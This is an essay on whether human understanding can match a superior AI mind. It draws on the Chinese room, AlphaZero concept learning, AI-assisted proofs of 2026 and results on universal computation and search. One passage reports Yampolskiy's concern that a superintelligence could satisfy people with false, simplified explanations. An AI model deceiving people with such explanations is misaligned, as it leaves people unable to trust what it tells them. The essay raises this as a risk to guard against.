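The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes those back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer running the program would do and still understands no Chinese, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

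According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes. The whole system understands Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker does although none of her neurons do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply say that his head would then contain two minds, only one of which would understand Chinese.

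Philosophers still disagree about whether the system understands anything, but both sides agree that the man doesn't, and that is enough to cast doubt on the fourth premise. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying the building is on fire. The man may copy out a reply that thanks the sender and asks where the nearest exit is, but stay at his desk because he doesn't know what either message means.

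A defender of the reduction claim can argue for comparing the superior mind with the person and the paper together. Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. But Einstein could read what he had written and use the ideas in it. In the Chinese room, the rule book and the notes contain everything specific to Chinese, and the man contributes only his willingness to follow instructions.

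Turing's clerk contributes little, since he could leave after a single step and hand his note to someone else. If a million clerks did one step each, the system would have exactly the same thoughts, even though each clerk was there only for a moment. If Bostrom is right that a gifted chimpanzee might learn the job, chimpanzees could replace the clerks without changing the thoughts. The abilities of such a system therefore aren't evidence of what people in particular can understand.

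Someone who ran a chess program by hand could beat the world champion in a game without a clock. In that sense he would have the program's ability. But he couldn't explain why he had moved a bishop, and he would have to run the program by hand again in the next game. The fourth premise is plausible if "do whatever that mind can do" means "produce the same output". It's false if that phrase includes understanding, which is what Aaronson's conjecture is about.

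### Explanations that can be taught

The best answer to this is that people understand things through compressed explanations, and nobody ever thought they did it by tracing steps. These explanations replace many steps with a few ideas, and one person can teach them to another.

For example, a clerk who adds up the first hundred odd numbers, from 1 to 199, will get 10,000, but he might not notice a pattern. Drawing the numbers as dots shows it. Three dots placed around two adjacent sides of a single dot make a two-by-two square. Five more dots make it three by three, and seven more make it four by four. Each odd number adds the next border to the square, so the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A child can learn this in a few minutes and then give the sum of the first million odd numbers. With a little more thought, the child can work out that the odd numbers from 101 to 199 add up to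 100² − 50², which is 7,500.

On this view, a superior mind's discoveries will have explanations like the one about the square, only harder. A human might need years of lessons to learn one of these explanations, but wouldn't have to work through the mind's program. This fits how people learn, and it excludes the dog, which can't learn from explanations. Deutsch's view is similar.

But the argument now depends on each of the mind's ideas having a short enough explanation, and on our being able to learn it, rather than on universality. McGinn and Fodor doubt that we could learn all of these explanations. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that they always exist.

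Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that decides whether to approve mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is easy for the applicant to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 could have changed the decision. Listing all hundred facts with their weights would be accurate, but people would learn little from it. He argues from a limit on data compression that a better summary can't always solve this problem. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information.

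The counting is correct, but Yampolskiy requires an explanation to be completely accurate, and people can understand things without that. A doctor can understand a fever without accounting for every molecule in the patient. Strings that can't be shortened also have no pattern, and a mind that makes discoveries is usually looking for patterns. The mortgage example is harder to dismiss, because some good judgements may depend on a hundred small considerations that no simple idea connects. A mind that could weigh all of them at once would be right more often than we are, but it couldn't teach us to make those judgements ourselves.

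### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides a small test of whether people can learn concepts developed by a machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered the game by playing against itself, so nobody taught it the concepts human players use.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They found signs that the program contained chess knowledge that people lacked. They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these concepts from prototype positions, which illustrate a concept well. The grandmasters got better at solving the positions. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

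The answer about compressed explanations needs this kind of evidence. The grandmasters didn't have to carry out AlphaZero's computations, even slowly. They learned from examples, as chess players usually do. The study also provides some evidence about the program's own concepts, whereas a mathematician who reads an AI's proof sees only what the AI produced.

The sample was very small, though, with only four people, all among the best players in the world. Players can also improve at a certain type of position by getting used to it, without being able to say what the good moves have in common. And the lessons could not have included any concepts AlphaZero may have that no method could extract. So the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how much they would still have to learn, and learning a few concepts is far from being able to play like AlphaZero.

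### Checking, following and extending a proof

In 1985 Lance Fortnow, now a leading complexity theorist, had just started graduate school when his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow tells the story in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He spent many hours decoding the notation and working through messy probabilities, until he felt that he had checked every step. When he started to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, which Fortnow could not give.

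Fortnow had checked that each step of the proof followed from the ones before, but he didn't know what the steps were for or why they worked together. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof, building on one by Alexander Razborov. Reworking or extending an argument is better evidence of understanding than repeating it, since people can repeat an explanation they haven't grasped.

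A person running a superior mind's program by hand would understand even less than Fortnow did in 1985. Fortnow knew what the symbols meant, but this person would be checking that each step followed the rules of the *program*, and might not know that the program was proving anything.

### How far people have followed the AI proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026, in the post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. AI had done much of the work on all three, and each came with a computer-checkable proof in Lean, but they differed in how much a human reader could get from them.

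The first two are about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows, and the Euler equations describe the flow of a fluid without internal friction. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. In September OpenAI had shown that a flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The November results were for fluids with no outside force, which is a harder case.

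The Euler proof, by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, was the most digested, and Tao called it human-readable. The Navier–Stokes proof, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, was only "technically" human-readable, but Tao could still explain how it worked. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao called this one of the expected ways to reach the result.

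People can also pass on the ideas behind such proofs in conversation. In September Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved, again with AI help, that an ideal fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him by phone, and Tao then described the strategy in a paragraph. You start with a flow and add a small ripple that varies much more rapidly than the flow around it. The slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, just in time for you to add the next, even finer one. The ripples hardly affect the slower flow, which makes the process easier to control.

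That paragraph is a compressed explanation of a long proof, and one person had taught it to another. But as Tao explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), the basic approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The case shows that people can follow an AI-assisted proof when they already have the main idea.

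### VP ≠ VNP after one day

Three days after Tao's list, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s, compares two ways of getting a single number or formula from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine products that take one entry from each row and column. The determinant subtracts some of these products, while the permanent adds them all.

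A table with twenty rows and columns gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows only like a fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) operations, up to a constant in the exponent. A fixed power *n*ᶜ equals 2 to the power *c* log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *c* log *n* for any constant *c*, so no fixed power of *n* is enough.

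Within a day, two experts could outline the argument. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. One uses an argument about the rank of a matrix, and the other uses diagonalization, a technique that shows an object isn't on a list by making it differ from every item on the list. Aaronson prefaced his outline with "From what little I understand so far". He thought that both companies' proofs did some clever "compression" before ending with a diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book".

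Aaronson and Fortnow couldn't tell from the outline how far the ideas could go. Mathematicians have found several barriers, or reasons why certain kinds of argument can't settle questions like P versus NP. Aaronson suspected there was an explanation for how the new proofs avoid one of these barriers, but he couldn't give it yet. Fortnow couldn't say what the result meant for geometric complexity theory, a long-running research programme that had taken a different approach to the same problem. He thought P versus NP was still far out of reach, while Aaronson wondered whether a solution might come the next day or in a year. If they had already understood the proof well enough to extend it, they would probably have had a better idea of what it could lead to.

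### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof came last on Tao's list because Alpöge released it only as Lean code, but its correctness was the easiest thing to settle. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier for any such release. He wanted to know if the Lean version of the hypothesis means the same as the usual one, if the code compiles, if the theorem it proves is the one announced, and if it takes advantage of a bug in Lean's own proof-checker. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library answered all four within a day. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that they used several different proof-checkers, which would all have to be wrong for the proof to fail.

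Buzzard nonetheless said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Everyone could be certain that the proof was right, but nobody could give Sipser the intuition.

The obvious obstacle was the proof's length, which shrank quickly. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original proof. The rest builds tools for it, including whole theories that Lean's library lacked. Within a week Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in two shorter versions, one with notes and a guide for human readers, and the other as compact as they could make it, at about 76,000 lines of code. At ten seconds a line, someone could read the compact version in about five weeks of full-time work, instead of 24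 years for the original.

Five weeks is an underestimate, because compact code is harder to read. But even if the true figure is a year, time no longer stops a number theorist from reading to the end. The remaining task is to find the ideas in the proof. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on related questions, had been developing his own way of reading the proof when the readable version appeared, and he still didn't find it elegant (*News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026). Over the next two days, volunteers made more than 2,000 further changes, which left it about as long as before. Dehaye thinks that shortening it much further will take a bigger idea. Two days is too short to show that he's right, but his account suggests that tidying up a proof is a different job from understanding it.

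Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof in this state. The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Persiflage, another number theorist, replied in the post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Conrad was thinking of a time when a proof couldn't exist unless its author understood it. The post compares Alpöge to someone who has found the right book in a vast library and taken it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. A later note withdraws the suggestion that all he did was find it. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are closer to Conrad's view. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so they don't think the AI has supplied one.

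This last dispute is mostly about a word. Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis in the sense that matters to anyone who wants to rely on it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians also wanted something else. Tao (2026) had worried about the same thing before the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. He wrote that the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting and that its main value was as a source of further advances, which a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil. In a lecture earlier that summer, which McBurnett quotes, he had urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs. He described the last stage of digestion as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

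### Is this any worse than before?

People often failed to understand one another's proofs long before AI wrote any. Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field, even after hearing their authors explain them. One was the PCP theorem, about proofs that can be checked by reading only a few randomly chosen places. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof of the theorem. A reader of Persiflage's post pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, although mathematicians accept it as true. So a few weeks of confusion about the Riemann proof is no sign that it came from a mind we can't understand.

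AI can also help people understand proofs, as it helped Moshkovitz with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. In the same post, Gasarch predicts that people will eventually read and understand the AI proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, though he adds "This will take time" after nearly every prediction.

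There is good reason to think he's right about the Riemann proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador notes that Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, compares the proof to Deep Blue's win at chess, which came from searching further than people can. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. No one person knows all of that well, but human mathematicians created it and teach it to their students.

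If this is right, the Riemann proof is fairly easy to reconcile with the reduction claim. It suggests that the AI's advantage over any one mathematician came largely from knowing more and searching faster. But the features that make the proof learnable also make it a poor guide to stronger systems. An AI that developed its own mathematics, as AlphaZero developed its own chess, might use concepts that people would take decades to learn, or would never learn. The AlphaZero study gives some reason to hope that people could learn such concepts, but chess has fixed rules that humans invented, and every idea in it is about how to win.

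Teaching also takes time, however good the teacher is. OpenAI released its 372 results in one day, and Fortnow took years to understand one of Håstad's. If stronger systems produce new ideas much faster than people can learn them, people could be capable of understanding any given idea and still understand hardly any of them. Someone who believes the reduction claim would call this a difference in speed, which the claim allows.

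A more serious worry is that people won't notice when an explanation has failed. Yampolskiy points out that adults often give children a simplified or false answer because the children couldn't follow the real one. He expects a superintelligence to have the same trouble with us, and thinks it could easily satisfy us with a false explanation. The best protection is to test whether people can do something new with what they have learned. A child who hears that a seed and an egg join in her mother's tummy can repeat this perfectly and still have no idea why she looks like her grandmother. The grandmasters had to solve chess positions, which is harder to fake than a feeling of having understood.

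## Running a known algorithm versus finding the right one

Rule 110, Wolfram's row of black and white cells, can run any program. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how. You translate the table of a Turing machine into a simpler system, which only removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. You translate that into an even simpler system, and then into a row of cells, with one pattern in the middle and two more that repeat forever to the left and right. If the Turing machine would stop, the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row.

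That starting row alone determines whether the computation is a chess game or a tax return. The rule is the same every time and doesn't help with choosing the row. People similarly need the right program to run, so the reduction claim needs its third premise, that a person can discover the program or receive it from someone else.

### How little it takes to be universal

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that Rule 110's running time grows only as a fixed power of the running time of the machine it imitates, not exponentially as researchers first thought.

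Language models are universal too, with some help. A model that can take in only a limited amount of text is a finite automaton, like the machines that failed to match a's with b's. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) overcame this limit by giving Google's Flan-U-PaLM an external memory to read and write. With the right prompts, the combination exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, without any change to the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The result was weaker because extra software had to pass information between the model and the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), a follow-up by Schuurmans and colleagues, shows that a model can be universal without this software. The model keeps adding symbols to the end of a text while reading on from the beginning, so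 the text serves as its tape.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* with 1,857 rules that together make up a universal machine. Nearly all of them have the form "if the next two symbols are these, write this one at the end". With its settings fixed, a model always gives the same output for the same input, so a model that follows each rule correctly once will always follow it correctly. Meta's Llama 4 followed every rule correctly. So did several kinds of small, untrained network with random weights, after the researchers had found a suitable code for feeding the symbols in and reading them out.

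A network that produces gibberish before training can discuss Proust afterward. Training doesn't change its size or speed and, according to Lewandowski and colleagues, doesn't extend the range of things it can compute. It improves what they call programmability, which is how easily someone can get the network to do what they want. A defender of the reduction claim can rightly say that the trained network differs in what it has stored, but universality doesn't explain how a mind comes to store the right things.

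Universality guarantees that a suitable input exists for any computable task. Some input would even make Llama 4 prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the input could contain a full description of a stronger system for Llama to simulate, one symbol at a time. But nobody could write that input without already having the stronger system. Even to make Llama follow the 1,857 rules, Lewandowski and colleagues had to find the prompt by automated trial and error, using feedback on which rules the model got wrong.

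### A monkey with a fast computer

In the LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant imagined giving an absurdly fast universal machine to a monkey. The monkey knows what it wants, such as unlimited bananas, but has no idea how to use the machine to get it. The participant expected to do better with the machine than the monkey, but still not to come up with a really good plan for changing the world, because they would have to think of the right algorithms themselves.

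The monkey doesn't have to follow a table of rules, live for three trillion years or find enough paper, because the machine does the computing. The monkey still fails, so it must lack something that a faster machine with more memory wouldn't supply. The participant's trouble with the machine is a milder case of the monkey's. This counts against the reply a defender of the reduction claim would make, that monkeys are below the threshold and people are above it.

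Another participant described choosing a procedure as a kind of design. Unlike Turing's clerk, the designer has to decide what is needed, work out the alternatives, search through them with whatever shortcuts they can find, and test the result.

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued in his chapter *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002) that the theory of Turing machines contributes little to understanding or building minds. In a lecture based on the chapter, *The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI* (2003), he added that several of the most popular AI textbooks hardly mention them. He saw no reason to believe that people or other animals have anything like a universal Turing machine's generality. He thought AI researchers needed to work out a mind's architecture instead, meaning which processes it contains and how they affect one another. In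 his sketch of a human-like mind, quick reactions, planning and the monitoring of its own thoughts run at the same time, and alarms can interrupt them. A Turing machine could imitate such a mind, but Turing's theory would not lead anyone to design it.

In *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!*, a review of the book in which Sloman's chapter appeared, DeJohn and Dietrich agree that everyday AI research doesn't need Turing machines, but reply that Turing's theory still explains what kind of machine a mind is. The defence is reasonable, though they concede that the hypothesis that thinking is computation "leaves all the hard work to do", because it doesn't specify which functions a mind computes. Someone who knew only that Einstein's mind was a Turing machine still wouldn't know how to think like Einstein.

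### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to use a fast machine without having any ideas. It gives defenders of the reduction claim their best answer, because a clerk could follow it by rote.

Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Finding them takes some work, but checking an answer takes one multiplication. In Levin's search, you run every possible program and check each one's output when it stops. Nearly all the outputs are wrong, but you keep going until a program produces 83 and 97.

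There are infinitely many programs, so you can't give them all equal time. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that a program *L* bits long gets a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the running time, so each extra bit halves its share. One way to arrange this is to run the programs in phases. In phase *i*, you run each program from the start for up to 2ⁱ/2ᴸ steps, so the limit for every program doubles with each phase.

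| Phase | Steps for a 2-bit program | Steps for a 5-bit program | Steps for a 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 256 | 32 | 1 |
| 15 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 32 |

With a suitable way of coding programs, the shares add up to no more than one, so phase 15 takes at most 2¹⁵ steps. If some 10-bit program solves the problem in 32 steps, checking included, it will succeed in that phase. All the phases up to then take at most about 65,000 steps in total. In general, if the best program is L bits long, the search takes about 2ᴸ times as long as that program needs to run and have its answer checked, even if you don't know which program it is.

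For a 100-bit program, about the length of thirteen typed characters, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. If the program takes one second to run, the search could take 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe. Aaronson's *k* of 10²⁰ assumes a clerk who already has the AI's program. If the clerk has to find the program too, the two factors multiply. An AI's program would presumably be much longer than 100 bits, which would make the search factor even larger.

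Someone who believes the reduction claim can accept these figures, because the claim allows for any finite number of years. The search shows that a person with unlimited time could find a program for any solvable problem whose answers can be checked by rote. But the search uses nothing that distinguishes people from other universal systems. The monkey could run it on the Dark Lord's machine if someone showed it which button to press, and Rule 110 could run it from the right starting row.

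### Searching with better guesses

Levin's method gives equal shares of time to all programs of the same length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a more general version in which each program's share is the probability the searcher already assigns to it. If the right program has a probability of *P*, the search takes about 1/*P* times as long as the program does. A searcher who knows enough mathematics to give the right 100-bit program one chance in a million therefore needs about a million times as long as the program, instead of 10³⁰ times.

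Until recently, learning good probabilities for programs in general was impractical. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), large language models can now encode them. Two searchers with identical computers could differ in search time by a factor of 10²⁴ on one problem and hardly at all on another, depending on how well each searcher's probabilities suited the problem. A faster computer would speed up the weaker searcher by the same factor on both problems.

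The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt used the size of the search as an argument against Bostrom. He imagined a Library of Turing containing every program up to about 10²⁰ characters long. He accepted that some program in it is far more intelligent than we are but thought nobody would find it, because trying them all is hopeless and we don't know a good enough shortcut. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the library must have some structure to guide a search, or programmers could never write anything useful. Evolution found the human brain without trying every arrangement of neurons, and people can take larger and cleverer steps than evolution does.

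Husfeldt had considered machine learning an unlikely route to superintelligence. Eleven years later it has produced systems that prove famous conjectures, so Häggström's optimism about shortcuts looks like the better guess. But shortcuts are a problem for the claim that the quality of a mind reduces to speed, memory and time. The library has structure, and one mind can be better than another at using it, which is what Pinker meant by the quality of an intelligence. Only speed would matter if the library had no structure, because every mind would then search it equally badly.

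### The constant in Hutter's algorithm

Levin's search multiplies the running time by an enormous factor. Hutter designed an algorithm that multiplies it only by five, which sounds as if it would nearly abolish the advantage of knowing the right program. You give it an exact specification of a problem, and it does three jobs at once:

- It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program meets the specification within some time limit.
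- It spends another 10 per cent working out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

The total time is at most

5 × *t* + *d* × (the time needed to work out *t*) + *c*

where *t* is the proven time limit of any program you care to compare it with. The constants *c* and *d* depend on that program but not on the input.

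Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps. Suppose a method exists that takes only about *n*² log *n* steps, and that someone could in principle prove this. Then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough tables nearly that fast, even if nobody has discovered the method.

However, *c* can be enormous. If the shortest proof that the method works is *m* bits long, *c* is roughly 40 × 2ᵐ⁺¹ × *m*² steps. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into two lines of text, and it makes *c* about 10³⁰⁹. That is negligible only for tables that take far more than 10³⁰⁹ steps to multiply, and tables that large could not be written down, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So, as with Levin's algorithm, not knowing the program adds an exponential amount of work, though here it is in the added constant rather than the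 multiplying factor.

### Better predictors have to be more complex

Levin's and Hutter's methods both need an exact statement of the problem. Much learning is less well defined, and consists of predicting what comes next from what came before. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on programs that make such predictions.

In Legg's setting, a predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, guessing each digit before it reads it. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, its guesses are always right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

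For any predictor, you can construct a sequence it will never learn by making each digit the opposite of what it guesses after reading the previous digits. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. It guesses 0 and the digit is 1, then it guesses 1 and the digit is 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and the predictor gets every digit wrong even though the pattern is easy to spot.

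A program that generates the sequence that defeats a predictor needs only a copy of that predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor, so a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must be at least about *n* bits long. Legg assumed unlimited time, memory and data, so the limit holds however much of these a predictor has.

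Learning to predict has no ceiling like the one Aaronson describes for computing power. One universal machine can compute every computable function, but no program can learn to predict every computable sequence, and any predictor can be improved. For example, you could add an instruction to the predictor above to expect 101010… until the data differ, and then to carry on as before. It would learn everything it could learn before, plus one more sequence. If a person learns by some fixed method, then to match every better learner they would need extra instructions as well as endless time and blank paper.

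However, the theorem is about the worst case. It relies on a sequence constructed to make a given predictor fail, and we have no reason to expect nature to produce sequences that way. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complicated the beginning. Any superintelligence that is a computer program will also have sequences it can't learn. So Legg gives us good reason to think that learners can differ in more than speed and memory, but no reason to think that the sequences we can't learn include any we would want to predict.

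### Answers that nobody can check by rote

Given unlimited time, one of Bostrom's hack writers could write every possible book of a certain length, like those in Jorge Luis Borges's imagined Library of Babel. One of them would be as good as *In Search of Lost Time*. Others would be the same book with a weaker ending, or with one character's motives slightly wrong on every page. He would have only a hack's taste to help him recognise the right one to publish.

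Many people who couldn't have written a great novel can recognize one, so his taste may be better than his prose. But a blind search needs a far more reliable judge than ordinary reading does. Even a judge who accepted only one bad answer in a billion, which no real critic could manage, would accept 10²¹ of 10³⁰ bad answers. Levin's search stops at the first answer the judge accepts.

Scientific theories are easier to check, but a search can still settle on a wrong one that fits the data. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory implies. General relativity accounts for the difference, but so did the astronomer Asaph Hall's 1894 suggestion that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's change takes far fewer symbols than Einstein's theory, so a search that checked only Mercury's orbit would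 probably have stopped there. Astronomers ruled out Hall's idea only after someone thought to check it against the Moon's motion.

Ernest Davis describes a mediocre scientist who rejected relativity. Even with time to try every theory, this scientist would reject relativity again when he reached it.

Hutter admits that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". A defender could reply that a superintelligence will also have trouble checking answers that can't be checked by rote. But minds differ in judgement as well as in invention. A strong chess player can see that a position is good when a beginner sees nothing special in it. The beginner could search for a program with better judgement and rely on it, but they would have to recognise better judgement to find it.

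### Programs that other people found

Most people never discover an important algorithm, and they don't need to. A child can learn in a few weeks the ten-digit notation that the Romans never found. The third premise allows for this. This reply holds that it's unfair to picture a lone clerk trying programs at random, because humanity has been searching for thousands of years and teaches its children the results. Hutter's algorithm can likewise remember the programs it has found, so that the huge constant slows it down only the first time.

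Building on earlier discoveries also reduces the searching needed for later ones. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of two 50-bit parts, and the first part solves a simpler problem whose answers people can check. If people find and store the first part before searching for the second, each search takes a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the total is about 2 × 10¹⁵ instead of 10³⁰. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reuses solutions in this way. After practising on simpler tasks, the system found a general method for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, where each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

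This is a good explanation of how people who can't discover much alone came to have quantum theory. Humans are also very programmable, in Lewandowski and colleagues' sense, since we can teach each other a procedure by describing it. Programmability may explain what separates us from elephants better than universality does. But it comes in degrees, and nothing suggests that ours is the highest possible.

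Someone also has to find a program before it can be taught. Bostrom's person with an IQ of 85 might learn some relativity from a patient teacher without being able to discover it. If people have to get their programs from a superintelligence, they are like a monkey whose fast computer came with the banana program installed. They benefit from the program, but that doesn't make them equal to whoever wrote it. A superior mind could also learn everything in our libraries and still be better than us at making new discoveries.

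The defender can still argue that humanity would eventually find everything by itself, one step at a time, but that depends on how far apart the steps are. A civilisation that can try 10²⁵ programs can use blind search to cross a gap of about 83 bits from what it already knows. As in Pinker's argument about theories, working a thousand times faster would add only ten bits. If its guesses were good enough to leave only half of the bits to chance, it could cross a gap of 166 bits at the original speed.

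## What computational complexity makes feasible

A person who already has the right program may still be unable to run it. To produce one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one), a language model with a hundred billion weights does about 10¹¹ small steps. In each, it multiplies a weight by some number and adds the result to a running total. If a clerk with pencil and paper takes ten seconds per step, then:

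10¹¹ steps × 10 seconds = 10¹² seconds ≈ 32,000 years

A clerk who started during the last ice age would be finishing the first word-piece about now. A reply of 300 word-pieces would take the clerk nearly ten million years. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would fill 80 million closely written pages, a stack about eight kilometres high.

Many clerks would be faster, because most of the multiplications don't depend on one another. Eight billion people could each do about a dozen and finish the word-piece in two minutes, plus the time it took to pass the results around.

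### Polynomial and exponential growth

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how much time, memory and other resources computations need. He points out that almost every problem people want to solve is computable, so it is more useful to ask whether they can solve it efficiently. Computational complexity theory studies these resource needs, which can differ as much as those of reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

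Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, because you multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*. It is exponential if adding one to *n* multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches, for example, takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

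Theorists call polynomial algorithms efficient and exponential ones inefficient. This is only a rule of thumb, since an algorithm that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless and one that took 1.00000001ⁿ would be fine for most purposes. Aaronson says that such algorithms are rare, and that why they are rare is an interesting question in itself. He finds this distinction more useful than asking whether a job takes ten seconds or twenty, which depends on current technology, or whether it takes a finite or an infinite number of steps, which is all the reduction claim considers but has little to do with whether anyone will ever finish the job.

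Aaronson illustrates this with a table that lists every possible conversation up to a certain length, with suitable replies. A machine could converse like a person just by looking up its replies. The table is finite, so even a finite automaton could use it, but the table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. Some of Searle's critics say that such a table wouldn't understand anything, whereas a program small enough to exist would need concepts and ways of reasoning to do the same job. If they are right, efficiency is part of what makes something a mind. Aaronson finds this idea very interesting but is reluctant to commit to it.

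### The extended Church–Turing thesis

Complexity theorists would count the clerk who needs 32,000 years for a word-piece as efficient, because twice as many word-pieces take roughly twice as long. The clerk is therefore slower than a computer by a large but fairly steady factor.

Adding a second tape or a two-dimensional sheet to a Turing machine changes its running time only polynomially. The extended Church–Turing thesis generalises this to the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physically reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown.

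The thesis partly supports the reduction claim. If the thesis is true of brains and AIs, two minds that run the same program never differ exponentially in how long they take. But it doesn't cover minds that run different programs for the same task.

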